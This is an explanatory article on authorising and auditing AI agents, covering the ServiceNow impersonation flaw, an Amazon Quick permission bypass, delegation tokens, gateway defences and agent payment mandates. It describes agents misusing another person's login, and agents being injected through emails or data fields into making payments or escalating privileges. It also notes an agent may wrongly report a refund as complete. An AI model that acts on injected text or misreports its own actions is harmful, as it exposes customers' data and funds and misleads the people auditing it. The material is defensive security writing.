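If an agent discloses another customer's record in 1% of sessions, a company with 100,000 sessions a day should expect 1,000 disclosures a day. If the sessions fail independently, the standard deviation is √(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 31, so the daily total will almost always be between 900 and 1,100.

Most published rates can't be used directly in this calculation because they apply only to sessions in which something could go wrong. In the first column of the password test, GPT-6 Sol changed another person's account in 10 of 35 runs, but all 35 runs had somebody else's login in memory. If 1% of a company's sessions had such a login in memory, and the agent behaved as it did in the test, the company would expect 100,000 × 0.01 × 10/35, or about 286, changed accounts a day. With no such sessions, it would expect no accounts to be changed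 this way, whichever model it used.

Errors can also share a cause. Suppose that on one day in 100 the company releases faulty instructions that make every session fail, and that no session fails on the other 99. The average is still 1,000 failures a day, but a spot check on any of those 99 days finds nothing.

As with the planted marker records, a 1% chance of disclosure per attempt builds up over independent attempts. Somebody who tries 69 times has an even chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁹) of getting another customer's record, and somebody who tries 300 times has a 95% chance. At 1%, 30,000 sessions produce about 300 disclosures, whether 30,000 people have one session each or 100 people try 300 times each. In the first case, about 300 of the 30,000 people see something they shouldn't. In the second, about 95 of the 100 people get another customer's record.

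Real attempts are rarely independent. In the mock shop, the most advanced model failed on every lookup and on no cancellation. A test with equal numbers of each would give a 50% failure rate, but an attacker would succeed on the first lookup and never on a cancellation, however often they tried. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell to 91.1 over ten rounds, whereas it would have fallen only to about 97 if the rounds had been independent and each as safe as the first. Later rounds were riskier than the first, so a company can't estimate the risk of a long conversation by testing only its opening question.

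Small tests cannot establish that a failure is rare. If n independent runs produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. In follow-up tests by So and colleagues, agents never misused a login in 720 runs where the note named the login's owner. The true rate could still be about 0.4%, or 400 failures per 100,000 sessions in which the agent sees someone else's login. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 independent runs without a failure. An ownership check in the API is easier to test, because the code applies the same rule to every call that reaches it.

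## ServiceNow in 2025: an agent that could be run as any user

An ownership check fails if the caller's identity is false. Large organisations use ServiceNow's software to handle support tickets, staff requests and internal records. In October 2025 Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found that an outsider could run ServiceNow's AI agents as any user, including an administrator.

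AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October, and ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts on 30 October. According to The Stack, ServiceNow emailed its customers but kept its advisory on a customer-only portal. The flaw was added to the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-12420 on 12 January 2026, 74 days after the fix. ServiceNow told Costello that the delay gave customers who host the software themselves time to update it.

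The CVE Program (2026) lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10, or "critical". ServiceNow said it had no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the fix, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. But Costello told TechInformed that conversation logs do not show whether an impostor started a conversation, so searching those logs alone could miss a past attack.

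### Why the first two faults did little alone

The flaw arose when ServiceNow extended an older chatbot to work with AI agents. The chatbot runs fixed workflows, such as resetting a password or filing a ticket, and people can use it from Slack or Microsoft Teams. Each outside connection uses a secret as its password, and ServiceNow then matches the person in the chat to a ServiceNow account. In 2025 the company's agent software included new connections of this kind for AI agents outside ServiceNow.

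These connections came with the same secret in every customer's system, and it never changed. Anyone who learned it could contact the chatbot of any customer where the connections were active. This alone gave an outsider no special rights, because ServiceNow still treated the person in the conversation as unknown.

The second fault was that the new connections linked that person to an account by email address alone, without a password or a second factor such as a code from an authenticator app. An outsider could now message the chatbot as the head of IT, but AppOmni still considered the risk from these two faults relatively minimal. The chatbot could do only what its workflows allowed, and its replies went to an address the outsider did not control. At worst, the outsider could send support staff a one-way message in a trusted colleague's name and hope somebody acted on it.

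The third fault was an example agent that ServiceNow supplied to customers, which could create records in any table of the database. The chatbot's API could start it, although administrators had generally believed that an agent could run only after somebody deployed it to a chat channel. ServiceNow stores user accounts and administrative roles as records too, so an agent that can create any record can create an administrator. The outsider couldn't read the replies but no longer needed to, because the agent did the work inside the system. In Costello's demonstration, the agent created an account with full administrative rights.

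Before each change, the agent asked for confirmation in the same conversation, so the impostor could answer as the administrator. This kind of confirmation can catch an agent's mistake when the user is genuine, but it doesn't protect against an impostor.

ServiceNow classed the flaw as "execution with unnecessary privileges", which describes the agent better than it does the account linking. Stronger linking would have kept the outsider from posing as an administrator, but even without it, an impostor could have done little through an agent with fewer privileges.

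### Four questions that need separate answers

ServiceNow's design ran together four questions that a system should settle separately.

| Question | What was enough at ServiceNow | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|
| Which integration is calling? | A secret common to all customers | A separate secret for each customer |
| Which person is speaking? | An email address | Login and a second factor when linking accounts |
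| May this person run this agent? | An active agent and a user with the necessary rights | A list of permitted users and channels, approval before deployment, removal of unused agents |
| May the agent do this? | A tool for creating any record, with confirmation in the same conversation | Narrow tools and approval outside the conversation |

If P stands for the set of actions open to each party, a request should be able to do only what lies in all three sets:

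allowed = P(integration) ∩ P(person) ∩ P(agent).

Impersonation changes only P(person). When the outsider posed as an administrator, P(person) included almost everything. The example agent's permissions also included almost everything, and the integration added no useful limit. If either the integration or the agent had been limited to filing tickets, the outsider could only have filed tickets.

Common advice about agents focuses on the permissions of the person an agent works for. Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), wrote that an agent working for an employee should have at most that employee's permissions, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I* (2026). He expects many jobs to call for narrower access. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes AWS's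 further recommendation that the services behind an agent enforce those permissions. Neither measure would have stopped somebody posing as an administrator at ServiceNow, because each service would have checked the administrator's permissions and allowed the change.

### Identifying the integration and the person

Suppose the booking company lets clinic staff reach its support agent from Slack. It should issue a different secret for each clinic's connection and record which clinic each secret belongs to. When a call arrives with clinic 112's secret, the company looks for the user only among clinic 112's staff, so a leaked secret exposes one clinic instead of 500. It is safer still for the connection to sign each call with a private key and for the company to store only the matching public key, because someone who copies the company's database then can't use it to sign calls.

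The company should also replace secrets regularly. It can accept both the old and new secrets for a day so that connections keep working, then cancel the old one. Using a standard protocol does not guarantee that credentials expire promptly. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) notes that A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, sets no strict expiry time for tokens used in sensitive operations. Its tokens also typically grant more access than the work requires, so a company that adopts A2A has to limit both token lifetime and access itself.

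A valid secret identifies the calling program but not the person typing. An email address doesn't prove the person's identity either, because colleagues, customers and strangers may know it. The bookkeeper should link her Slack account by logging in on the booking company's own page with her password and second factor, then confirming which Slack account to connect. The company then stores the pair of accounts and treats later messages from that Slack account as hers. She needs to check which Slack account the confirmation names, because somebody else could start the process from their own account and send her the link to complete it. If she approved it, the company would treat their messages as hers.

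According to AppOmni, requiring a second factor to link accounts would have stopped the ServiceNow attack at the impersonation stage. It warns customers that selecting the option in ServiceNow's settings is not enough, because the script that links accounts must also carry out the check. Testers should therefore try to link an account without the second factor and check that the attempt fails. Forcing everyone to log in through the organisation's central login system would not have been a reliable substitute, because an agent with such wide powers could have changed the login settings.

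Even after the bookkeeper has linked her account, the booking company depends on the Slack connection to identify the sender of each message correctly, so a thief with the clinic's secret might still be able to send messages as her. The company can ask her to confirm a change of bank details in its own application, where the thief isn't logged in.

### Which agents people can run, and with which tools

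ServiceNow's other API for outside agents required a ServiceNow account. Both APIs passed requests to the same internal system for running agents, so the account requirement protected only one of the two routes to that system. A company can avoid this by checking permission at the point where an agent starts, whichever route the request took. For each agent, the company lists the people and connections that may run it and refuses all others.

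The same rule can apply to every tool call. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports that Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, call refusing tool calls by default the most critical design pattern for agent security.

Refusal by default does little if one permitted tool can do almost anything. The booking company's agent needs only a tool that creates a booking, with fields for the patient, date and time. A tool that adds a row to any table could also create staff accounts and grant them rights. Default permissions need the same scrutiny. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* reports that AWS took until September 2026 to deal with a default role that let someone with one agent's stolen credentials access other agents in the same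 account.

Some tools will remain powerful. If the support agent proposes to make someone an administrator, the application should show a second administrator the exact account and role, and ask them to approve the change in their own login session. An impostor who controls the conversation then cannot approve the request.

ServiceNow first responded by replacing the secret and removing the example agent. That blocked the known attack, but customers can build agents that are just as powerful, so AppOmni recommends reviewing each one before it goes live. The reviewer can consider what somebody posing as an administrator could do with each of the agent's tools. Costello also told The Stack that companies should keep an inventory of their agents and what they can do, and routinely check it for excessive powers. He said customers often have limited control over the agents a vendor supplies and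 must wait for the vendor to fix them.

An active agent can be attacked even if no one has deployed it to a chat channel, so unused agents also need attention. ServiceNow's management tool flags agents unused for more than 90 days, and AppOmni advises customers to review and remove them. An example agent that is active from installation could still be attacked during its first 90 days, before the tool flags it, so it would be safer for vendors to supply examples switched off.

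These limits are also needed when every user is genuine. CyberScoop reports on earlier research in which AppOmni found that a ServiceNow user with few rights could leave instructions in a data field for a more privileged user's agent to read. That agent could then get more powerful agents to change records or open restricted ones. Default settings had grouped agents into teams and let them find one another. The attack worked even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on. ServiceNow said the behaviour was intentional and updated its documentation. Putting agents with different functions in separate teams would limit which tools an injected instruction can reach, but better account linking would not help.

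### Amazon Quick in 2026: a ban missing from the API

Amazon Quick, an AWS service for business data and AI agents, had a narrower fault: its users had logged in properly, but the service did not always check whether they were allowed to use an agent. Administrators could ban chat agents through custom permissions. Jason Kao, the founder of Fog Security, applied the ban to a whole account, logged in as an ordinary user and sent a question straight to the API. The agent answered, according to Help Net Security's *Amazon Quick authorization bypass let users reach blocked AI chat agents* (2026). The ban had removed the agents from the user interface, but the API did not enforce it for chats.

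Kao, writing as jcow (2026), reported in *QuickSight Authorization Bypass* that the API did enforce the ban on requests to list agents, so a tester who tried only that operation would have concluded that the ban worked. Quick also creates a default agent in every account, so there was always one to talk to. AWS's general permission system could not block it, and the only alternative was to move users to a role that could do little except view dashboards.

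Kao reported the fault on 4 March 2026, and AWS finished the fix on 12 March. AWS rated the fault's severity as "none", published no advisory and did not notify customers. Kao objected that administrators had been unable to enforce their own restrictions and that AWS should have told them. He compared the control to a closed door that AWS had described as locked. In May, AWS told Help Net Security that the fault had put no customer data at risk and that customers did not need to do anything.

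Some of the evidence supports AWS. Kao saw no access to other customers' accounts, and his test produced only a reply about mangoes. According to the documentation he cites, the default agent's access to company data depends on the user's permissions. But a hospital might ban chat agents because its rules forbid staff to put patient records through a language model, even records they are allowed to read. According to AWS documentation, the assistant can also act outside Quick through connectors to other services. Kao has the stronger case on notifying customers, because a customer that had to prove its ban worked needed to know that it had failed.

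In August AWS added an option to block new AI features in Quick until an administrator allows them. Previously, every user received new features on release (*Amazon Quick adds deny by default for custom permissions*, 2026). The option helps administrators who would otherwise learn of a feature too late, but it works only if the API enforces it. A company can test this by banning a test user and then trying every API operation with that user's login.

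### Administrative changes that need an immediate alert

An alert on tenant mismatch would not have caught the ServiceNow attack, because the impostor appeared to be an administrator of the same organisation. The change the attacker then makes is easier to spot. Costello told TechInformed to look for an IP address that differs from the administrator's usual one and for an agent-created account with an external email address. Either sign can be innocent, because contractors often have external email addresses and a message sent through Slack may arrive from Slack's servers. Even without these signs, a new administrator account created by an agent should trigger an immediate alert.

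The booking company should also raise an alert for any other change that could give someone lasting control, such as an agent granting administrative rights to an existing account, weakening the login rules, or opening an API that needs no login. It should do the same when anyone changes an integration's secret or its linking rules, adds a powerful tool to an agent, reactivates a retired agent, or switches off logging.

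These events are rare enough for somebody to examine each one. Help Net Security reports that Rittenhouse and Johnson advise companies to collect at least 30 days of data before tuning detection rules for agents. But an alert on new administrators can start on the first day. If the booking company appoints six administrators a year, an alert on every appointment would fire about once every two months. An alert limited to agents would normally never fire if staff always make these appointments by hand.

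The alert should identify the agent, the integration, the network address and the person in whose name the agent acted. Delegation tokens that name both agent and person make this easier. A log that names only the administrator would point investigators to the victim of the impersonation. Since the administrator may be the victim, the alert should go to a second administrator or the security team, through a channel the agent cannot change. An agent can create an account and give it rights within seconds, so the new account should have no administrative rights until whoever receives the alert confirms it.

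## Proposed standards for delegating authority to agents

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) was prepared for the OpenID Foundation, an industry body that maintains a widely used login standard. It reports that outside services often can't distinguish an agent's actions from the user's, and recommends replacing this impersonation with delegation, using tokens that identify both the user and the agent.

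OAuth already provides most of the parts needed to delegate authority to agents. South considers them adequate when one company controls both the agent and the services it calls, and the user is waiting for the result. They may fall short when an agent works across companies, runs for days, or has to respect several people's permissions at once.

### A token for the bookkeeper and the agent

OAuth token exchange can produce such a token. When the bookkeeper asks about her clinic's double charge, the support application sends the company's login server one token that identifies her and another that identifies the agent. The server verifies both, checks that this agent may act for clinic staff, and issues a new token for the work. A simplified version of the new token has five fields.

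| Field | Value | What the billing API checks |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Bookkeeper, clinic 112 | Does her clinic own every record in the call? |
| Actor | Support agent | May this agent use the billing API for customers? |
| Audience | Billing API | Is the token meant for this API? |
| Scope | Read invoices | Does it cover the requested operation? |
| Expiry | 10:15 | Is the token still valid? |

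The billing API first checks the login server's signature, because without it anyone could have written the token's fields. It then rejects the token if it has expired or its audience is another service. The audience check matters because an agent uses many tools. If the scheduling connector leaks its token, a thief can't use it to read invoices.

Next, the API looks up the agent, checks that the token's scope covers the operation, and runs the ownership check described earlier. A request to read invoice 7714 passes, but a request to refund it fails because this token permits only reading, even though the agent is allowed to issue refunds in other tasks.

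Anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it, so it should expire within minutes. A stricter kind works only for a caller that proves it holds the matching private key. This makes a stolen token much less useful, but Surapani and colleagues point out that holding the key doesn't prove the model chose the action for a legitimate purpose.

According to South, the user appears in the subject field, but the agent may appear in either of two other fields, depending on the design. An API that checks only one of those two fields could mistake a delegated call for the user's own, so the login server and every API behind it have to agree on which one identifies the agent.

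The permission "read invoices" also doesn't specify which invoices or for what purpose. Another published OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a token carry details such as "refund invoice 7714, up to $90". Surapani and colleagues note that no standard provides a common vocabulary for these details, so each company has to define its own.

### What the user, the agent and the task have in common

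The overlap rule from the ServiceNow case can include the task as well. For calls through a single trusted integration, it becomes:

allowed = P(user) ∩ P(agent) ∩ P(task).

Suppose the bookkeeper may read her clinic's invoices and change its address, while the agent may read any clinic's invoices, issue refunds and reset accounts. She asks whether the company charged her clinic, clinic 112, twice in March, which requires only the March invoices. The overlap between her permissions, the agent's permissions and the task's needs is therefore reading clinic 112's March invoices. If an old support ticket contains an injected request to change the clinic's address, the request fails because the task doesn't require an address change.

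Refunds are harder to fit into the formula. The bookkeeper can't issue them herself, so the overlap would exclude every refund. The company can define a joint action, "refund through the support agent", and add it to both sets. Her set then limits refunds to clinic 112's payments, and the agent's set limits the amount.

The agent already has the refund tool, but it still needs permission to go from investigating to issuing a refund. Zhou and Zhang distinguish a grant, which passes part of the user's authority to an agent for a task, from an approval, which confirms a sensitive action or extends the grant. When the agent finds the double charge, the application can show the bookkeeper the invoice and the amount, and her approval extends the grant to cover that one refund.

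P(user) needs care when several people will read the answer. South describes a finance director whose agent answers questions in a group chat. The agent can read salaries because the director can, so it may reveal them to everyone in the chat. To avoid this, the agent should use only data that every member of the group may read. South finds that no popular protocol supports agents shared this way. If a clinic's owner asks about staff pay in a Slack channel that includes the receptionist, the booking company's agent would have to reply privately.

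The user's permissions can also change while a token is still valid. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) of Huawei object that a token's contents stay fixed after the server issues it. They would instead store each delegation in a central authorisation system, with conditions that the system checks at every request. An employee could, for example, let an agent read her mailbox only from inside the company's network. If a clinic dismissed its bookkeeper at 10:05, the agent could lose her authority at once instead of at 10:15, when its token would expire. However, every call would then depend on the central system. A ten-minute token is probably good enough for reading invoices, but the booking company could reasonably require a fresh check for refunds and resets.

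### A read-only task that ends in a payment

The overlap must still apply when one agent hands work to another. Surapani and colleagues give an example in which it doesn't. A user asks a coordinating agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that asks for a payment. The coordinating agent passes the payment request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user's task is read-only. The finance agent then makes the payment by calling a payment tool with a valid credential. The payment service correctly identifies its caller but cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

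| Handover | Authority in the example | Authority after narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| User to coordinating agent | Read and summarise invoices | Read and summarise invoices |
| Coordinating agent to finance agent | Everything the finance agent can normally do | Read the invoices it needs for the summary |
| Finance agent to payment service | A valid payment credential | None, so the service refuses |

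Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives a rule that would prevent this. In simplified form, if Sₖ is what the agent at step k may do and Rₖ₊₁ is what the next agent's role permits, then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∩ Rₖ₊₁.

The finance agent's role allows it to read and pay invoices, but the coordinating agent can pass on only permission to read them, so the finance agent can only read them. No agent in the chain can receive more permissions than the one before it. Muruaga requires the surrounding infrastructure to calculate the overlap between an agent's role and the permissions passed to it, because an agent that has followed an injected instruction can't be trusted to limit the next agent's permissions.

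The rule is useless if the finance agent can switch to its own service account. The payment service therefore has to reject any payment request without a delegation from a user, even from an agent it can authenticate.

Token exchange can record the whole chain of agents, but Muruaga points out that recording a chain doesn't reduce anyone's permissions. Surapani and colleagues found that permissions didn't narrow from one agent to the next in any of the three arrangements they assessed: MCP with OAuth, Amazon Bedrock Agents, and an illustrative workflow between two organisations. On Bedrock, according to Amazon's documentation, one agent calls another under its role's permissions, regardless of what the user delegated.

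A company can narrow an agent's permissions at each handover in two ways. The coordinating agent can ask the login server for a more limited token, which keeps control in one place but adds a delay. Or the company can use token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, which let an agent add its own restrictions to a token and prevent later holders from removing them. South notes that these tokens work without contacting the issuer, which also makes them harder to cancel. The first method is simpler for the booking company because it runs its own login server.

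### The proposals and their status

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the OAuth specifications. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, so an individual draft is only its authors' proposal. A working group may later adopt and revise the draft, and the IETF may eventually publish it as a specification.

| Proposal | What it offers | What it leaves open | Latest status found |
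|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | Tokens that can name both user and agent | Narrowing at each handover | Published by the IETF in 2020 |
| *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* | One framework for identity, delegation and audit | Cancelling authority when a task changes | Individual draft, version 03, July 2026; no working group had adopted it by 16 August |
| Cross App Access | Central control over links between applications | Applications that don't trust the same login provider | Okta's name for an approach set out in an IETF working-group draft, October 2025 |
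| Task tokens | A token for each piece of work, exchanged for narrower credentials | A common format | Advice from OpenAI, August 2026 |
| NIST's work on agent identity | An account of gaps in identity and audit | Detailed requirements | Concept paper, 2026 |

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, the broadest of these, treats an agent as a running program with delegated authority and calls for systems to preserve the user's identity for permission checks and audits. Surapani and colleagues say that it covers more of the problem than any other document they reviewed, but that it only implies the need for checks at the time of each call. Suppliers may claim to comply with it, but its text can still change.

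Cross App Access, from the identity-management software company Okta, deals with agents that move between applications. An employee logs in through her employer's login provider, and the agent uses the provider's statement of her identity to obtain a token for another application. The employer decides centrally which applications may connect, so she doesn't have to approve each link. This suits a large company with one login provider, but many of the 500 small clinics that the booking company serves may not have one.

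In OpenAI's design, the system creates a task token when a user gives an agent work. The token is tied to that user and to the running agent, and it can also reflect the permitted purpose. The agent's software later exchanges the token for short-lived credentials, each limited to one resource and action, so the company can refuse an action before a usable credential for it exists. OpenAI also advises companies to keep credentials out of the text the model sees, so that an injected instruction can't get the model to repeat them.

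The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its cybersecurity centre has published a concept paper on agent identity. According to Surapani and colleagues, the concept paper says that business audit systems were not designed for chains of agents and calls for logs that the agents can't alter. A concept paper sets no requirements, so a company can't yet use it to claim that it meets a NIST standard for agent identity.

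MCP's authorisation rules are further along because developers already build to them. The revision of 28 July 2026 requires clients to specify which service a token is for, and lets an agent start with a narrow scope and request a broader one when an operation needs it. These rules govern only the connection between an MCP client and a server, and build on OAuth 2.1, which is still a draft.

These proposals cover different parts of the problem, and the booking company doesn't have to wait for all of them. It controls its login server, its agent and its billing API, so it can use token exchange between them now. It needs a shared standard when its agent acts in a clinic's accounting software, or when a clinic's own agent calls the booking company. Newer protocols for agent payments add signed mandates and signed web requests.

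### Forbidden combinations of permitted actions

A token can permit two actions that are harmful only in combination. For example, an agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and send email outside the company can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. A service that checks each call separately will allow both.

Muruaga's remedy is a gateway between the agent and its tools that keeps a history of the session. The model can't alter the history or get around the gateway. Before each call, the gateway checks that

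- the agent belongs to the recorded chain of delegation
- the action is within the agent's scope and budget, and completes no forbidden combination
- the request belongs to this task and the current policy
- a high-impact action has a single-use approval for exactly that action
- the store for audit evidence is available
- the action fits the purpose declared at the start.

If any check fails, the gateway refuses the call. For combinations, let H be the types of action already used in the session and X the list of forbidden pairs. The gateway refuses a new action of type t if

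{h, t} ∈ X for some h in H.

The booking company could put "read patient records" and "email an outside address" on the list, so that once the agent has read a patient's record, it can't send outside email for the rest of that session. Each user's session needs its own history, or one clinic's lookup would block another clinic's email.

Muruaga's system can also forbid specific sequences of more than two actions, because an agent could get around a ban on pairs of actions. For example, it might read a record, copy it into a harmless-looking file, and send the file to a colleague.

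Muruaga proves that no series of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome if that outcome needs at least one pair of actions on the list. When the agent attempts the second action of the pair, the first is already in H, so the gateway refuses. The proof depends on the list being complete and staying fixed during the session, and on the gateway handling calls one at a time. If two agents in the same session ask to read and to send at the same moment, and the gateway checks both requests before recording either, it will allow both.

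### What the tests found

Muruaga tested whether the gateway would block an attacker's call, assuming the model was already doing what the attacker wanted. The tests used InjecAgent, a public set of attack scenarios, and AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. In AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate one. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

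| Attack | Without the gateway | With the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent: stealing data (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo: sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| AgentDojo: destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The gateway was strong against data theft, which usually takes two steps, but much weaker against a single harmful action that the agent had permission to take. It depended heavily on the list of forbidden action pairs. When Muruaga removed one pair, 39.9% of the data-stealing attacks on InjecAgent succeeded. On AgentDojo, 18 attacks got through. Fourteen used the same type of action as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event, and in the other four the list lacked the pair "read, then delete".

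The protection made the agent less useful. Across 949 combinations of a user's task and an attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person's approval. In the Slack setting, completion fell from 73% to 60% even with simulated approval. The booking company would face the same problem if its rule were too broad. For example, a ban on outside email after the agent reads an invoice would stop it from emailing the bookkeeper her own invoice. The company could treat "email the address on file" as a separate type of action and forbid only emails to other addresses.

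Session history may not be the only way to stop theft. Muruaga also ran Progent, which checks each tool call and its arguments against written rules. Progent blocked all the attacks in the settings available for comparison, with similar task completion. A company that can write precise rules for recipients and amounts may therefore need fewer forbidden combinations.

All the benchmarks were synthetic, and Muruaga designed the additional attacks meant to get around the gateway. One of those attacks succeeded by reading data in one session and sending it in another. This gap matters for agents with long-term memory, because a record saved in one session is still available in the next, when the history is empty. The company could close part of the gap by marking saved records as confidential and adding that mark to the history whenever the agent retrieves one.

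### When a correctly delegated agent does the wrong thing

Strict checks on user, agent and task don't ensure that the agent makes the correct decision. The support agent could use a valid token and stay within its limit, yet refund a March invoice that the clinic owed. The 60.4% of direct-harm attacks that passed Muruaga's gateway are failures of this kind, which Muruaga says the system isn't meant to prevent.

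OpenAI describes an invoice agent that tries to renew a subscription within its payment limit. It says ordinary software would stop because its rules don't cover renewals, while an employee would recognise the new commitment and ask. OpenAI proposes limiting the agent to its task and requiring independent approval for anything that creates a commitment.

Limiting an agent's token to its task works only if the system can express the task precisely. Suppose clinic 112 has 40 paid invoices. With a token for "refunds up to $200 each", a mistaken agent could pay out as much as $8,000. A token for "refund invoice 7714, up to $90" would limit the loss to $90, even though the agent would be no more reliable.

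Somebody has to turn the bookkeeper's sentence into those limits. If the agent's model does it after reading outside text, an injected instruction can influence the limits too. South suggests that a model translate the request into formal rules, the user approve the instruction, and ordinary software enforce the rules. Surapani and colleagues consider the translation unsolved, because the service receiving the call still can't evaluate the task without trusting the model that described it. Ibrahim and Li think listing every allowed action is unrealistic. They would limit access to resources instead, for example by letting an agent edit proposals but not budgets.

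The booking company can avoid much of this difficulty because its tasks are repetitive. The bookkeeper can select the invoice on a page and press "request a refund", and the application can fill in the invoice and amount from the database. An open-ended assistant can't rely on such forms, so delegation protects it less.

### Fine permissions without constant consent

Narrow permissions could produce too many consent requests to manage. South gives the example of an analyst who tells an advertising agent to move its budget to the best-performing campaigns. The agent may make hundreds of calls within seconds. If the analyst had to approve each one, she would soon approve the requests without reading them. Surapani and colleagues add that people who face too many prompts choose broad "remember my approval" settings, which restore the wide permissions the company was trying to avoid.

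This is a good argument against asking about every action, but a weaker one against narrow permissions, which software can check without asking anyone. South proposes that an administrator or user set limits in advance on budgets, data and the number of calls, and that the system ask only about unusual actions. Surapani and colleagues suggest letting low-risk reads proceed with a narrow token and a log entry, having the service check medium-risk operations, and requiring a person to approve payments, deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders.

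If 1% of the booking company's 20,000 daily calls need a customer's approval, customers get 200 requests a day, or one per clinic every two and a half days. People are much more likely to read those than the 40 a day each clinic would get if every call needed approval.

The approval request should show the bookkeeper what the agent will do, to which account and for how much, and which documents led it to propose the action. A prompt that reads only "Allow this action?" is not enough. She should be able to approve once, reduce the amount or refuse. An existing OpenID specification for approvals on a separate device lets the system send the request to her phone while the agent continues other work.

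South acknowledges that when limits are set in advance, a grant broad enough to let an agent adapt gives it more authority than any single step requires. It is unclear how often people will approve a harmful request. Muruaga's test simulated the approval, so it did not measure fatigue or careless consent.

### An audit record from the user to the effect

Only 28% of organisations in a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata (cited by Surapani and colleagues) could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems. OpenAI says the evidence should connect the person who started the work to the running agent, the task, the action and its effect. The record for the bookkeeper's refund could look like this.

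| Part | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| User | Bookkeeper, clinic 112 | Verified token |
| Agent | Support agent, its version and running instance, and any agent that handed it the work | Verified tokens |
| Task | Task number, "investigate March double charge", and its limits | The application, when the task began |
| Action | Refund $90 on invoice 7714, the rule that allowed it, and the approval number | The gateway |
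| Effect | Refund number, time and new balance | The billing API |

Log entries for an agent's actions should not depend on the model's account of what it did, because that account may be wrong. For example, it may describe a refund as complete when the API refused it. The log should also identify any outside text that influenced the request, such as a support ticket, so that an investigator can find the source of a prompt injection. It should include refused calls, because they may be the only sign of a failed attack.

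The gateway should log the user, agent, task and proposed action before it forwards a call, then add the result when the API replies. For example, if an agent is refunding a clinic and the connection fails before the reply arrives, the incomplete record shows that the refund may or may not have gone through. The agent should then look up the task number in the billing API before it tries again, or it may pay the clinic twice.

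Every component has to pass on the task number. Without it, an investigator would have to match the coordinating agent's log with the finance agent's by time, which is unreliable when many tasks run at once. Two organisations would also have to agree on how to exchange these records, and Surapani and colleagues found no established way to do so.

An attacker who controls an agent may try to erase the evidence. Muruaga's system makes changes detectable by including the hash of each record, a short digital fingerprint, in the next one:

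hₖ = hash(recordₖ, hₖ₋₁).

Changing or deleting a record in the middle breaks the chain, but cutting records off the end leaves a shorter chain that still looks valid. The booking company therefore has to regularly store the latest hash somewhere the agent can't reach. Muruaga's gateway also refuses every action when it can't write to the audit store. That is sensible for refunds, but it means the agent stops when the log fails. The company might accept this for payments and resets but still let the agent answer questions about opening hours.

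A full record of prompts, documents and answers would itself be a large collection of patients' and customers' data. For most investigations, the invoice number, the amount and the document's hash are enough, and the company can keep the documents in each clinic's own store under the usual permissions. As Surapani and colleagues describe, even a complete, signed record can prove that the bookkeeper's login approved the task, but not that she understood what the agent would do, so the company should keep a copy of the approval request exactly as she saw it.

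## Agent payment protocols

The booking company can issue and check its own tokens, but an outside shop can't rely on them. If a clinic's agent orders a printer, the shop doesn't know the agent, and the clinic's bank doesn't know what the clinic told the agent to buy. Agent payment protocols give these parties signed records that each can check for itself.

Google announced one such protocol, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. In April 2026 Google released version 0.2, which lets an agent pay while the user is away, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open login standards. The FIDO Alliance (2026) is using AP2 and a related contribution from Mastercard as starting points for its own payment specifications, so the details may still change.

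### Mandates in AP2

AP2 records a user's authority in signed documents called mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers what it may spend and goes to the companies that process the payment. According to *AP2 Mandates*, from the documentation for UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds.

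Both kinds of mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, while a closed mandate authorises a specific basket and charge. If the user is present, she approves the closed mandates herself. If she will be away, she approves open mandates beforehand, and the agent signs the closed ones later. Version 0.1 had separate intent, cart and payment mandates, and some researchers still use those names.

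AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the user to approve the mandate on a screen that runs without a language model, so an injected instruction can't change how the screen displays it. The signature can come from the user's own digital credential or from the company that provides the agent. If the company signs, the shop has to trust its word that the user agreed.

### A $199 purchase with a $200 limit

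AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample mandates for an agent that buys a pair of shoes while the user is away.

1. The user approves two open mandates. The checkout mandate allows one pair of a named shoe from one shop, and the payment mandate allows up to $200 to that shop. Both name the agent's public key and expire after an hour.
2. The agent finds the shoe for $199, and the shop signs an offer with the item and price.
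3. The agent signs closed mandates for that offer. Both contain the offer's hash, which ties the payment to the basket.
4. The agent sends the payment mandates to the user's wallet provider, which checks them and issues a payment token.
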